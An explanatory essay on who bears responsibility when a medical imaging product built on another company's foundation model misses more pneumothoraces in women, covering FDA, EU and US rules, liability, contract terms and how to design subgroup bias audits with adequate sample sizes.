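Regulators direct nearly all their questions about patient subgroups to the device manufacturer, even when a model trained by someone else caused the gap between them. A hypothetical case makes it easier to judge whether this is fair and whether it protects patients.

### One missed pneumothorax

Suppose a model developer trains a backbone on radiographs from a chain of veterans' hospitals, where nine in ten patients are men. A manufacturer freezes the backbone, trains an adapter on top and sells the resulting pneumothorax detection software to a hospital. As in the earlier example, the software misses 10% of cases in men and 30% in women. It misses a small pneumothorax in a woman who arrives with chest pain, the radiologist agrees with the negative result, and by morning the pneumothorax is large.

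The model developer did not know that anybody would use the backbone to look for pneumothorax, but it could have found out in an afternoon that only one patient in ten in its data was a woman. It could have collected more radiographs of women, or tested whether the backbone worked as well for women as for men on a few common diseases. At a minimum, it owed its customers an accurate description of the patients in the data and of any weakness it had already found.

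The manufacturer had chosen the disease, the patients and the threshold, but it may never have seen the training data. Testing the finished product on a few hundred radiographs of women with a confirmed pneumothorax would still have revealed the 30%, though not its cause. The manufacturer could then have tried to close the gap or narrowed the intended use. It had a duty to the hospital to run that test and report the result honestly.

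The hospital could have found only limited information about the software in public documents. According to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*, public summaries of 510(k) clearances often use generic language, so a buyer may not be able to tell that a product contains a foundation model. Most of these summaries also lack details on sample sizes and demographic representation, according to a 2025 analysis cited in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). Still, the hospital could have asked for results by sex or run the software on its own archived cases. It could not change the software's design, but it could have refused to buy the software. It owed its patients reasonable care in choosing and supervising its tools.

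The radiologist could see the image and so was best placed to catch this particular miss, but had almost no chance of noticing the bias. If the instructions had warned about the bias against women, the radiologist could have looked more closely. Without a warning, the radiologist owed the patient the ordinary care of a competent radiologist, whatever the software showed. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) describes the position as "no-win" because physicians answer for AI-assisted decisions they may not fully understand.

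The patient could have known nothing and changed nothing. She probably had no idea that software had read her radiograph.

### Should responsibility follow knowledge and control?

A natural answer is that each party should answer for what it knew and could have changed. It seems unfair to blame people for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. It is also pointless, because the threat of blame prevents harm only if it falls on someone who can act on it. Lawyers and economists who focus on deterrence therefore look for the party that could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost.

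In this case, the developer knew what data the backbone was trained on and the manufacturer knew how it would be used, but neither knew both. If responsibility requires full knowledge, neither party can be held responsible. The developer can say that it never recommended the backbone for pneumothorax, and the manufacturer can say that nobody told it the patients in the data were mostly men.

Both excuses look weaker if each party is judged by what it could have found out with reasonable effort. The manufacturer could have measured the gap without knowing anything about pretraining, but the developer could not have tested products that did not yet exist. The manufacturer should therefore answer for how the finished product performs, and the developer for describing its data and known faults accurately.

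That division works well for women, who make up about half of most hospitals' patients, but much less well for small groups. A manufacturer may find only a dozen children with a rare disease, too few for a useful estimate, and the composition of the training data may then be its only warning of bias. Manufacturers therefore depend more on the developer's disclosures for rarer groups.

It is also more efficient for the developer to correct a fault once than for, say, 20 manufacturers building on the same backbone to each find it and work around it. This is a good reason to make the developer investigate faults that its customers report, but it doesn't excuse a manufacturer that never looked for them.

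Ignorance can also result from a choice. A developer may choose to keep its data secret, and a manufacturer may choose a backbone for its low price or accuracy despite being unable to inspect it. If not knowing were a complete defence, both would have a reason to avoid finding out. A party that takes on a risk it cannot examine should generally bear the consequences or pay someone else to bear them.

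### The FDA's focus on the finished device

The FDA divides responsibility in much the same way. Its 2026 discussion paper proposes that manufacturers evaluate the finished device, "and not the foundation model standing alone", as Innolitics quotes it, so a manufacturer could not excuse a gap by blaming its supplier. But the FDA has no comparable authority over the supplier, because a company that sells only a general-purpose model is usually not selling a medical device. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had gone further in *Safe before sale* (2023), arguing that foundation models need additional oversight of their own because they are new, complex and without clear safety standards.

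#### The proposed master file

The FDA's partial remedy is a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. A master file is a confidential set of documents that a supplier gives the FDA to consult when it reviews another company's product. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to drug regulation when she spoke to MedTech Dive. The maker of a gel capsule may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug company that buys the capsules, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess the drug.

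According to Innolitics, the FDA would like the file to contain:

- the model's architecture;
- where the training data came from;
- known ways in which the model fails in healthcare;
- benchmark results by subgroup;
- guardrails;
- commitments to notify customers of updates;
- whether audit logs are available.

Covington explains that a manufacturer could refer to the file in its own submission only with the file holder's authorisation. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and manufacturers would still have to prove independently that their devices are safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

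Permission to refer to a master file does not normally include permission to read it, so an FDA reviewer might know that the backbone performs worse on women while the manufacturer does not. The reviewer could ask the manufacturer for more evidence on women, but could not reveal why. The manufacturer needs the subgroup results at least as much as the FDA does, and needs them before it starts building, because it chooses the backbone.

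The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Developers might hesitate because medical devices are a small market for a company that sells a language model to every industry. A file also takes work to write and maintain, and promises about updates limit what the company can do with its model. A written list of known failures may also become evidence in a lawsuit.

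Innolitics is more hopeful. It thinks developers could compete for medical customers by publishing this kind of information, because a well-documented model makes a manufacturer's review easier. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on the most advanced AI models, goes further and argues from other industries, including healthcare and aviation, that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. This may be true of a developer that finds a fault and fixes it, but it is much less likely if the developer records a gap between men and women and keeps selling the model unchanged. Developers therefore have the least incentive to file for the models the FDA most needs to know about.

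### What developers must document

#### The European Union

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market to document them. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty with fines since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to document models that were already on the market when the duty began.

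A developer has to prepare two sets of documents. The first, which the authorities can request, covers the model's design, training and testing, the origin and main characteristics of the data, and any methods the developer used to detect identifiable biases. The second is for companies that build products on the model. It must help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and it covers the type and origin of the training data, but its list of contents does not mention methods for detecting bias. A manufacturer therefore has to argue that a known gap is one of the model's limitations, which is a sound argument but one it should not have to make.

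Two exceptions are important in radiology. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare either set, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Many radiology backbones are also probably not general-purpose models under the Act. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggested that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A backbone that turns a radiograph into a list of features cannot generate any of these. The language model behind a report-drafting product may well be covered, but the image model behind the pneumothorax product is not.

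Article 25 of the Act partly fills this gap. The provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. This duty would cover a chest radiograph backbone, again with an exception for open-source components. For medical devices, it also starts only in August 2028.

#### The United States

The closest American duty falls on companies that sell certified electronic health record systems. Under a rule finalised in late 2023, they must disclose 31 "source attributes" of the predictive AI tools they supply, including the composition of the training data, fairness testing and external validation. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has proposed to abolish the requirement, saying it has not been shown to be clinically useful. The proposal was not yet final in August 2026.

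In his Regulatory Review essay, Michael Craige objects that HHS has misunderstood who needs the disclosures. He argues that they were always mainly for hospitals' purchasing officers and quality committees, rather than bedside doctors, because those staff would otherwise have to investigate every product from scratch. He is right, and his point applies especially to small hospitals. But even the existing rule would probably not have helped the hospital in the example, because the rule covers tools that come with the record system, and hospitals often buy radiology software separately.

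A bill in Congress, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, would require the Federal Trade Commission to set transparency requirements for model developers within a year of enactment. For now, an American manufacturer has to rely mostly on what the model's developer is willing to disclose.

### Who pays the injured patient

#### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

A harmed patient should not have to work out which company knew what, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, largely removes that burden. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. Because patients sue under national law, delays and differences between countries may matter at first.

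Under the new directive, software is a product whether the buyer installs it or uses it over the internet. Liability is strict, so a patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The manufacturer of the finished product is liable. If the product is defective because the manufacturer built in a defective component, the component's maker is liable too, and the patient can claim the full amount from either. A model developer can therefore be a defendant, unless it supplied free open-source software outside any commercial activity. It has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. In the example, the developer would argue that the backbone was sound and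 that the manufacturer chose the wrong threshold. The manufacturer would argue that no threshold could have separated features the backbone had made identical.

If a defect and another person's act, such as the radiologist's mistake, together cause an injury, both companies remain fully liable to the patient and can try to recover a share from that person afterwards. A hospital that substantially modifies a product, for instance by retraining it on its own images, may become liable as its manufacturer.

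The directive also makes evidence easier to obtain. Once a patient has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. The court will also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. From August 2028, a manufacturer that never examined its data for bias might face this presumption.

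#### The difficulty of proving causation

Even so, inherited bias is hard to prove in an individual case, because every product misses some patients. Let *p* be the false-negative rate in men and *q* the higher rate in women. Out of all the women whom the product misses, the share it would have caught had it worked as well for women as for men is

(*q* − *p*) / *q*.

With *q* = 30% and *p* = 10%, this share is two-thirds, so the gap more likely than not explains why the product missed this woman. That is enough to meet the usual standard of proof on that point in American civil courts. With *q* = 15%, the share is only one-third. It exceeds one-half only if *q* is more than twice *p*. The calculation assumes that closing the gap would not make the product miss any woman whom it now detects. She must also show that the radiologist would have acted on a flag and that earlier treatment would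 have helped.

Lawsuits cannot replace testing before sale, because a gap of five percentage points could injure many women without any of them being able to prove that it caused her injury.

#### The United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential statement of the common law, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the product and this caused the defect. A developer that only sells general access is fairly well protected. One whose engineers help the manufacturer build the adapter is more exposed to liability, which is reasonable because it then knows the use as well as the data.

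FDA premarket approval blocks many state-law claims against a manufacturer, but 510(k) clearance generally does not. A patient may also sue the radiologist and the hospital for negligence.

### The US duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination on grounds of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every American hospital. In 2024 HHS added a rule on "patient care decision support tools", which covers anything from a paper flowchart to the pneumothorax product. The rule prohibits hospitals from discriminating through such tools. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

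In the proposed version of the rule, quoted in a document from AAPM, the American medical physicists' association, HHS explained that organisations are not liable for algorithms they did not develop, but may be liable for decisions they make in reliance on them. HHS said that, in judging whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it may consider the hospital's size, whether the hospital used the tool as intended, what the manufacturer told the hospital, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating tools.

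The rule fits inherited bias badly because the duty to identify tools covers only those with inputs that measure race, sex or another protected characteristic. A calculator that asks for the patient's race is clearly covered. The pneumothorax product takes only an image, although its backbone may pick up the patient's sex from that image. A hospital could therefore search its software for such inputs in good faith and never examine the product that misses three in ten women. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but a hospital will not know it has a problem unless it measures the gap.

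The duty not to discriminate falls on the organisation that receives the federal money, which for a radiologist is usually a hospital or a group practice. It does not normally extend to the companies that built the algorithm. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, complained in May 2024 that the clinician was now "solely" liable when an algorithm discriminates, Law360 reported. This exaggerated the clinician's liability, though he was right that the developers are not normally covered.

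The duty was still in force in early December 2026, though weaker than in 2024. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's extension of sex discrimination to gender identity but left the rest of the duty on decision tools in place. More importantly, in April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give low priority to cases about unintended disparities, and inherited bias is nearly always unintended. HHS has rewritten its Section 1557 rules twice since 2016, so hospitals should check the current text.

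### What providers and industry asked for in October 2026

Comments on the FDA's discussion paper closed on 19 October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups used their comments to ask the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. In an earlier letter, *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, the American Hospital Association listed bias among the problems that existing device rules do not fully address.

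The providers are right about testing before sale, for the reasons given above. Their argument makes companies rather than doctors responsible for that testing, but "developers" in this debate usually means whoever makes the device. It leaves open how to divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the company that trained its backbone. Providers also keep some responsibility. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well, which in her experience does not always happen, but that healthcare institutions should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

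ATA Action, a telemedicine lobby group, also wants manufacturers to be accountable. It adds that the FDA should compare a device with the care a patient would realistically get without it, which in rural areas may be none, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*. This comparison is a sensible way to decide whether a patient is better off with the device, but not whether a gap in performance between groups is acceptable. Software that misses 30% of pneumothoraces in women may be better than having no radiologist at night, but that does not excuse a manufacturer that could have reduced the figure to 10%.

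The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers, foundation model companies and health systems, asked the FDA to judge devices on specific tasks and under defined conditions of use. It also wants the agency to consider any human reviewer between the output and the patient when it assesses the consequences of a wrong output. Considering the reviewer makes sense for errors that a reviewer can see, but not for bias, which is rarely visible in a single patient.

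### Contract terms

Who is responsible in practice will therefore depend largely on contracts. The manufacturer needs promises from the developer, and the hospital needs corresponding promises from the manufacturer.

| Subject | Manufacturer's contract with the developer | Hospital's contract with the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Training patients by sex, age, race, country and site, as far as known; known failures; subgroup results | Test results by subgroup with confidence intervals; the name and version of the backbone |
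| Testing | The right to test the model by subgroup and share the results with regulators and customers | The right to test the product on the hospital's own cases before accepting it |
| Changes | A fixed version, with notice before any change or withdrawal | Notice of any change to the backbone, adapter or threshold |
| Faults | A deadline for investigating a reported gap and for telling other customers | A deadline for a correction or warning; the right to suspend use without penalty |
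| Regulators | Permission to refer to any master file; help with regulators' questions | The documents the hospital needs for its duties under Section 1557 |
| Records | Logs showing which version produced each output | Scores, thresholds and versions for each patient, kept long enough for a claim |
| Compensation | Payment for losses caused by undisclosed faults in the model, backed by insurance | Payment for losses caused by the product, backed by insurance |

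Information and testing rights matter most, because without them a party may not discover a gap until it has injured someone. A promise of compensation is worth little if the contract caps it at a year's subscription fees, and some standard terms forbid medical use altogether, which would leave the manufacturer with no claim. In the EU, a contract cannot limit what a company owes an injured patient, but it can affect how companies share the cost. For example, a manufacturer can agree to waive its claim against a small software supplier, so it should check whether the supplier's standard terms include such a waiver.

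Small manufacturers will find many of these terms hard to obtain. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a study by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that the FDA's approach to AI already favours a few well-funded vendors. Such vendors can also negotiate with a large model developer more easily than a start-up can. A manufacturer that has to accept standard terms should at least make sure they allow subgroup testing, and should set aside money to replace the backbone if the results are bad.

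## Choosing the patient groups and assembling the test data

The right to test a product by subgroup is of little use if the auditor tests the wrong groups, or has too few sick patients in a group to tell good performance from bad. The auditor therefore has to start from the product's intended use, and choose the groups and plan the test data before running any test.

### From the intended use to a list of failures

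*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts an engineering method called failure modes and effects analysis. The auditors first write down the product's intended use and its intended impact, which is the change in care it should bring about. For the pneumothorax product, the intended use might be to flag suspected pneumothorax on adults' chest radiographs in an emergency department, for a radiologist to confirm. The intended impact would be earlier treatment.

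The auditors then trace an image's path from the scanner to the score, and the patient's path before and after that process. At each step they ask what could go wrong, for whom, and what would happen next. They use the answers to list failure modes, which are errors that recur under the same conditions.

The auditors give each failure mode a risk priority number to decide which to investigate first. The number combines scores for severity, for how often the failure occurs and, where useful, for how easily staff would detect it. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, one of the co-authors, used scales from 1 to 4 in an example audit of software that detects hip fractures. A severity of 4 meant that the failure could injure or kill. An occurrence of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months. She left out detection because staff could not easily have detected most of the failures, so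 the scores would have been nearly the same.

Hypothetical scores for the pneumothorax product might look like this, with the two scores multiplied:

| Possible failure | Severity | Occurrence | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a small pneumothorax in a woman | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Misses a pneumothorax in a patient who has no chest drain yet | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Mistakes a skin fold for a pneumothorax in an older patient | 2 | 4 | 8 |
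| Misses a pneumothorax on images from one old portable machine | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Misses a pneumothorax in a patient with a rare lung disease | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The number only ranks the risks, and Liu and colleagues warn auditors not to treat it as a measure of safety or set a pass mark for it. It also has a flaw for bias audits, since a failure that affects a small group gets a low occurrence score just because the group is small. The product might miss every pneumothorax in patients with the rare lung disease, and the hospital would see only one such case a year. It is safer to score occurrence by how often the product fails within the group, which would raise the last row from 4 to 16.

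### Choosing the groups in advance

Auditors can define some patient groups by characteristics that medical studies routinely report, such as age and sex. Other groups depend on the task, and auditors usually have to label them by hand. For example, doctors treat many pneumothoraces by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on later radiographs. In an example that Liu and colleagues reproduce, a pneumothorax model had an AUROC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 on images with a drain and 0.77 on images without one. The model had partly learned to detect drains, so it performed worse on patients without one. Those patients most needed the model, because patients with a drain already had a diagnosis.

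Auditors find further groups by looking through the product's errors. In the hip fracture audit, patients with abnormal bones or joints appeared repeatedly among the errors. Oakden-Rayner then labelled every such hip in the data and found an error rate of 50%, against 2.5% overall. A breakdown by age and sex alone would probably have missed the difference.

For the pneumothorax product, a reasonable list to start from would be:

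| Characteristic | Why the product might perform differently | Where to find the information |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Breast tissue overlies part of the lungs | Hospital record or image header |
| Age band | Older patients more often have other lung disease | Hospital record or image header |
| Race and ethnicity | Access to care, severity at diagnosis, and the hospitals patients use | The patient's own report |
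| Insurance or deprivation | Later diagnosis, less access to newer equipment | Billing record or home address |
| Scanner | Manufacturers process contrast and sharpness differently | Image header |
| View | Staff usually image patients who cannot stand from front to back, with a portable machine | Image header |
| Site | Patients, staff habits and equipment all differ | Hospital record |
| Chest drain; size of the pneumothorax | The product may rely on the drain or miss small cases | A radiologist's labels |

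The list excludes children because the intended use covers only adults. If the hospital is likely to run the product on teenagers anyway, the auditor should add them.

Combinations of characteristics also matter. Suppose a product misses 30% of cases in young women and older men, but only 10% in young men and older women. If the four groups are the same size, it misses 20% of cases in each sex and each age group, so separate breakdowns by sex and by age would show no disparity.

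Auditors cannot test every combination of patient characteristics and scanner. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and three scanners make 120 groups, most of them nearly empty. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

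The auditor should therefore write down a short list of main groups, with a reason for each, before seeing any results. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, suggest drawing the list from published evidence, clinical experts and people with relevant experience as patients. They also recommend looking at other groups afterwards, to catch gaps that nobody predicted. The auditor should treat any gap found this way as tentative until a new, larger sample confirms it.

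### Whether to use race categories

The main argument for using race categories is that an auditor cannot find a racial gap without them. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, cite earlier research in which chest radiograph classifiers underdiagnosed Black patients, women, young people and people on low incomes more often than other patients. Withholding race from a model does not remove the risk of a racial gap, because the model can infer race from other data without being trained to.

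The arguments against using racial and ethnic categories are that they are crude and easy to misread. Alderman and colleagues point out that countries define race and ethnicity differently, and that in some places tribe or caste is more relevant. A broad category such as "Asian" can also hide a gap that affects only some of the people in it. They accept that ancestry sometimes matters biologically, as it does for the gene that causes sickle cell disease, but argue that race is more often associated with illness because of deprivation or discrimination. A reader who sees only a table of results by race may wrongly conclude that biology explains the difference. In a small dataset, an unusual category may also reveal who a patient is.

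These are good reasons to be wary of using race as an input to a product, but weaker reasons not to measure the product's results by race. If the product misses more disease in Black patients, they are worse off whether the cause is biology, poverty or an old scanner. An auditor should use the categories patients chose for themselves, keep them as detailed as the number of patients allows, and report insurance, site and disease severity alongside them.

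### When the records lack race, sex or age

Public test data often lack basic patient information. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) audited a model on 1,500 test images from VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection. The image headers gave a usable sex for only 49% of the images and no age for 69%. Race and insurance were not available.

Information missing from a dataset may exist elsewhere. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) treated age and sex as unavailable for MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a Boston hospital. Pham and colleagues obtained both, along with race and insurance, from linked hospital records. For CheXpert, the Stanford collection, race comes in a separate file. An auditor should look for such sources before rejecting a dataset, and a hospital collecting new test data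 can ask its patients.

If neither is possible, researchers sometimes estimate race from surnames and home addresses. The estimates are wrong for some patients, which usually makes a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a product misses 30% of cases in one group and 10% in another. If a fifth of the patients assigned to the first group actually belong to the second, the first group's miss rate appears to be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%. The measured gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16, even if every label in the second group is right. Estimating race from the radiograph is riskier, because poor image quality could cause errors in both the estimate and the product's output.

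Dropping patients with missing information can bias the audit. Alderman and colleagues note that records of underserved patients are more likely to be incomplete. The auditor should keep these patients in the overall results and also report them as a separate "unknown" group. If the product misses 12% of cases among patients with a recorded ethnicity and 25% among the rest, a breakdown that covers only recorded ethnicities leaves out many of the patients whose cases are most likely to be missed.

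### What STANDING Together asks of datasets

Alderman and colleagues' paper presents the recommendations of STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, including patients, clinicians, data scientists and regulators. Participants voted on the wording over several rounds. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who create datasets and 11 are for those who use them to build or test products.

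Dataset creators should describe, among other things:

- where the data came from, how they selected patients, and which groups are missing;
- who recorded each personal characteristic, preferably the patient, and how many entries read "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say";
- how much information is missing, and whether more is missing for some groups;
- who or what assigned the diagnostic labels, and which labels carry a high risk of bias;
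- any changes to the data, such as merged ethnic categories, estimated values or synthetic records.

The advice on labels draws on the well-known failure of an American algorithm that used patients' past healthcare costs to measure how much care they needed. Because the health system had historically devoted too few resources to Black patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

Dataset users should choose groups in advance, report the product's performance in each group with the uncertainty of each estimate, and plan how to reduce any risk they find. If they cannot meet a recommendation, they should say so and explain why.

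The STANDING Together recommendations are voluntary and set no minimum number of patients and no fixed list of groups. Alderman and colleagues intended this, because they wanted thoughtful answers rather than ticked boxes and because the important groups vary from country to country. But a manufacturer that builds on another company's foundation model can follow the recommendation on documentation by explaining that it knows nothing about the pretraining data, which is honest but leaves the buyer with the same risk. The recommendations work better as a list of questions to put to a supplier than as a standard for passing or failing a product.

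### How test data go wrong

#### Overlap with pretraining data

A test overstates a product's performance if the product's backbone has already been trained on the test images. The pretraining data for RAD-DINO, a radiology backbone, include CheXpert, so Askari and Golnari treated its results on CheXpert as an upper bound. With a simple adapter on a frozen backbone, RAD-DINO reached an AUROC of 0.772, against 0.733 for BiomedCLIP, a more general biomedical backbone. It is unknown how much of that lead comes from RAD-DINO's earlier training on the images.

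Overlap can also hide bias. A backbone may have learned useful features for the particular women in its pretraining data and still work badly for women at other hospitals.

The auditor should ask the developer which image collections it used for pretraining and avoid them. If the developer will not answer, the safest test images are ones taken after pretraining ended. The auditor should still exclude any patient whose earlier images might have been in the pretraining data, because two radiographs of one person can look very similar. If the backbone runs on the developer's computers, the contract should forbid the developer from keeping the test images. Otherwise the developer could train the next version on them, making them unsuitable for later audits.

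#### Labels taken from reports

In most large public collections, such as ChestX-ray14, a program extracted the labels from the original reports, and such programs often mishandle negation. Rafferty and Rajan show a MIMIC-CXR report that the program labelled as pneumonia, although it contained the phrase "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

Two radiologists checked 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 images for each of six labels, to see how common such mistakes are. They agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels, depending on the radiologist and the dataset. For pneumothorax, agreement was between 20% and 40%.

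Rare findings made up a much larger share of the sample than of the whole collections, so these figures are not error rates for the collections. With 20 images per label, an agreement of 20% means four images, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 42%. Some pneumothoraces may also have been hard to see on the frontal image alone. But the programs clearly made many of the mistakes. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist disagreed with the label of 70 images, and the original report supported the radiologists in 64 of them.

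Errors on this scale make an audit nearly meaningless. If only 30 of 100 images with a pneumothorax label show one, a perfect product will flag only those 30 and appear to have a sensitivity of 30%. A worse product, trained on labels from the same program, could score higher by repeating the program's mistakes.

An audit therefore needs a reference standard that does not depend on the original report. Computed tomography (CT) shows small pneumothoraces that can be invisible on a radiograph, but doctors order it for only some patients, often the sicker ones. For the rest, at least two radiologists should read each full-resolution image separately, without seeing the product's output, and a third should settle disagreements. One reader is not enough, because the two radiologists in Rafferty and Rajan's check disagreed about whether to accept the label for about one image in five. The auditor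 should also report how often the readers disagree in each patient group, because frequent disagreement over women's images would make the measured sensitivity for women less trustworthy.

#### Data from a single hospital

Rafferty and Rajan also measured how badly a test at one hospital can mislead. They used four public collections: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health, and PadChest from a Spanish hospital. They trained seven types of neural network on each collection to recognise five diseases or the absence of any finding, and then tested every network on all four. Results for DenseNet-161, one of the strongest networks on its own data, were typical:

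| Trained on | AUROC on the same collection | AUROC on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.55 to 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.88 | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.92 | 0.52 to 0.72 |
| PadChest | 0.94 | 0.58 to 0.81 |

A hospital that tested the PadChest model only on its own patients would have thought it excellent. Still, the size of these drops should be interpreted with some caution. A network trained in Boston did no better than chance on images from Stanford, although the same program had labelled both collections. This seems more likely to be due to differences in how the images were prepared than to differences between the patients. The networks were also conventional and trained on a single collection, whereas foundation models are usually trained on several.

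In another experiment, Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to recognise which collection an image came from. It identified 98.5% of images correctly on average across the four collections, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Scanners, image processing and text printed on the films all leave recognisable traces.

They also found lower AUROCs for women than for men in all three collections for which they had patients' sex. They blamed poor results in some groups on under-representation, but their figures do not fully support this. Women made up 53% of the PadChest patients, yet the AUROC was 0.91 for women and 0.96 for men. People over 65 made up 63%, and the model did worse on them than on people aged 40 to 64. Including enough patients from a group is necessary for testing a product in that group, but does not guarantee that the product will work for them.

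### How many patients an audit needs

Suppose the auditor expects the pneumothorax product to have a sensitivity of 85% in some group, and wants a 95% confidence interval that extends 5 percentage points either way. The number of diseased patients needed is

*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the expected sensitivity, *d* is the margin of 5 points, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or about 196.

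Only patients with the disease count towards the 196. If 5% of patients have a pneumothorax, the auditor needs 196 / 0.05 = 3,920 patients from the group. If the group makes up 8% of all patients, the hospital has to examine 3,920 / 0.08 = 49,000 patients to find them. To measure sensitivity as precisely for the women in that group, it would need about 98,000.

Even this may be optimistic, because the calculation assumes a sensitivity of 85% and the auditor is looking for groups in which the product does worse. At a true sensitivity of 70%, the same precision requires 323 diseased patients. Specificity is much easier to measure, because more than 3,700 of the 3,920 patients do not have the disease.

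Showing that sensitivity is lower in one group than in another takes more patients still. For two groups with equal numbers of diseased patients, each group needs

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two sensitivities, *z*₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Detecting a fall from 85% to 80% requires about 900 diseased patients in each group.

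The groups need not be equal in size, however, and a hospital usually has plenty of majority patients. If the majority group has *k* times as many diseased patients, the auditor can divide its term, *p*₁(1 − *p*₁), by *k*. When the smaller group makes up 8% of patients, *k* is 11.5 and the smaller group needs only about 540 diseased patients. Finding them at 5% prevalence still means examining about 135,000 patients across both groups.

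An audit with only 196 diseased patients in the smaller group would miss a real fall of 5 points about six times in ten, so finding no significant difference is not evidence that the product works equally well in both groups. The audit report should give the confidence interval for the difference to show readers how large a gap the audit could have missed.

Public collections rarely come close to these numbers. The 1,500 VinDr-CXR test images include seven with a pneumothorax, so one extra miss raises the false-negative rate by 14 percentage points, even before the auditor divides the patients by age or sex. Rafferty and Rajan selected 20,817 images from PadChest, of which 48 showed a pneumothorax, and set aside only a tenth of the patients for testing. Such collections are useful for rehearsing an audit, but they contain too few cases to determine whether a product is safe for a particular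 group.

### Finding enough patients

#### Enrichment

The auditor can avoid reading 49,000 radiographs by using an enriched test set, which deliberately includes a larger share of diseased patients, or of patients from a small group, than a hospital would normally see. To build one, the auditor searches several years of archives for likely cases, confirms them against the reference standard and adds a sample of patients without the disease.

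The search method can hide the bias the auditor is looking for. If the auditor searches for reports that mention a pneumothorax, the test set will contain only cases the original radiologist noticed. If radiologists overlook small pneumothoraces more often in women, those missed cases will be absent from the test set and the product will look better for women than it is. The auditor should also search other sources, such as CT scans from the same day, records of chest drains and discharge diagnoses.

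Enrichment also distorts any measure that depends on how common the disease is. If the product has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, then 89% of its alerts are correct in a test set where half the patients have a pneumothorax, but only 31% are correct in a hospital where 5% do. The auditor has to recalculate such figures for the hospital's patients.

#### Pooling hospitals

Combining data from several hospitals provides more patients and shows whether results hold in more than one place, which the FDA also wants to see. But patients at one hospital share scanners and staff, so each adds less information than a patient from somewhere new. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by

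1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of diseased patients per hospital and ρ measures how similar results are within a hospital. If ρ is 0.02, 196 patients from four hospitals are worth only about 100 independent patients. The same number from 14 hospitals are worth about 156. It is therefore better to take a few patients from many hospitals than many patients from a few.

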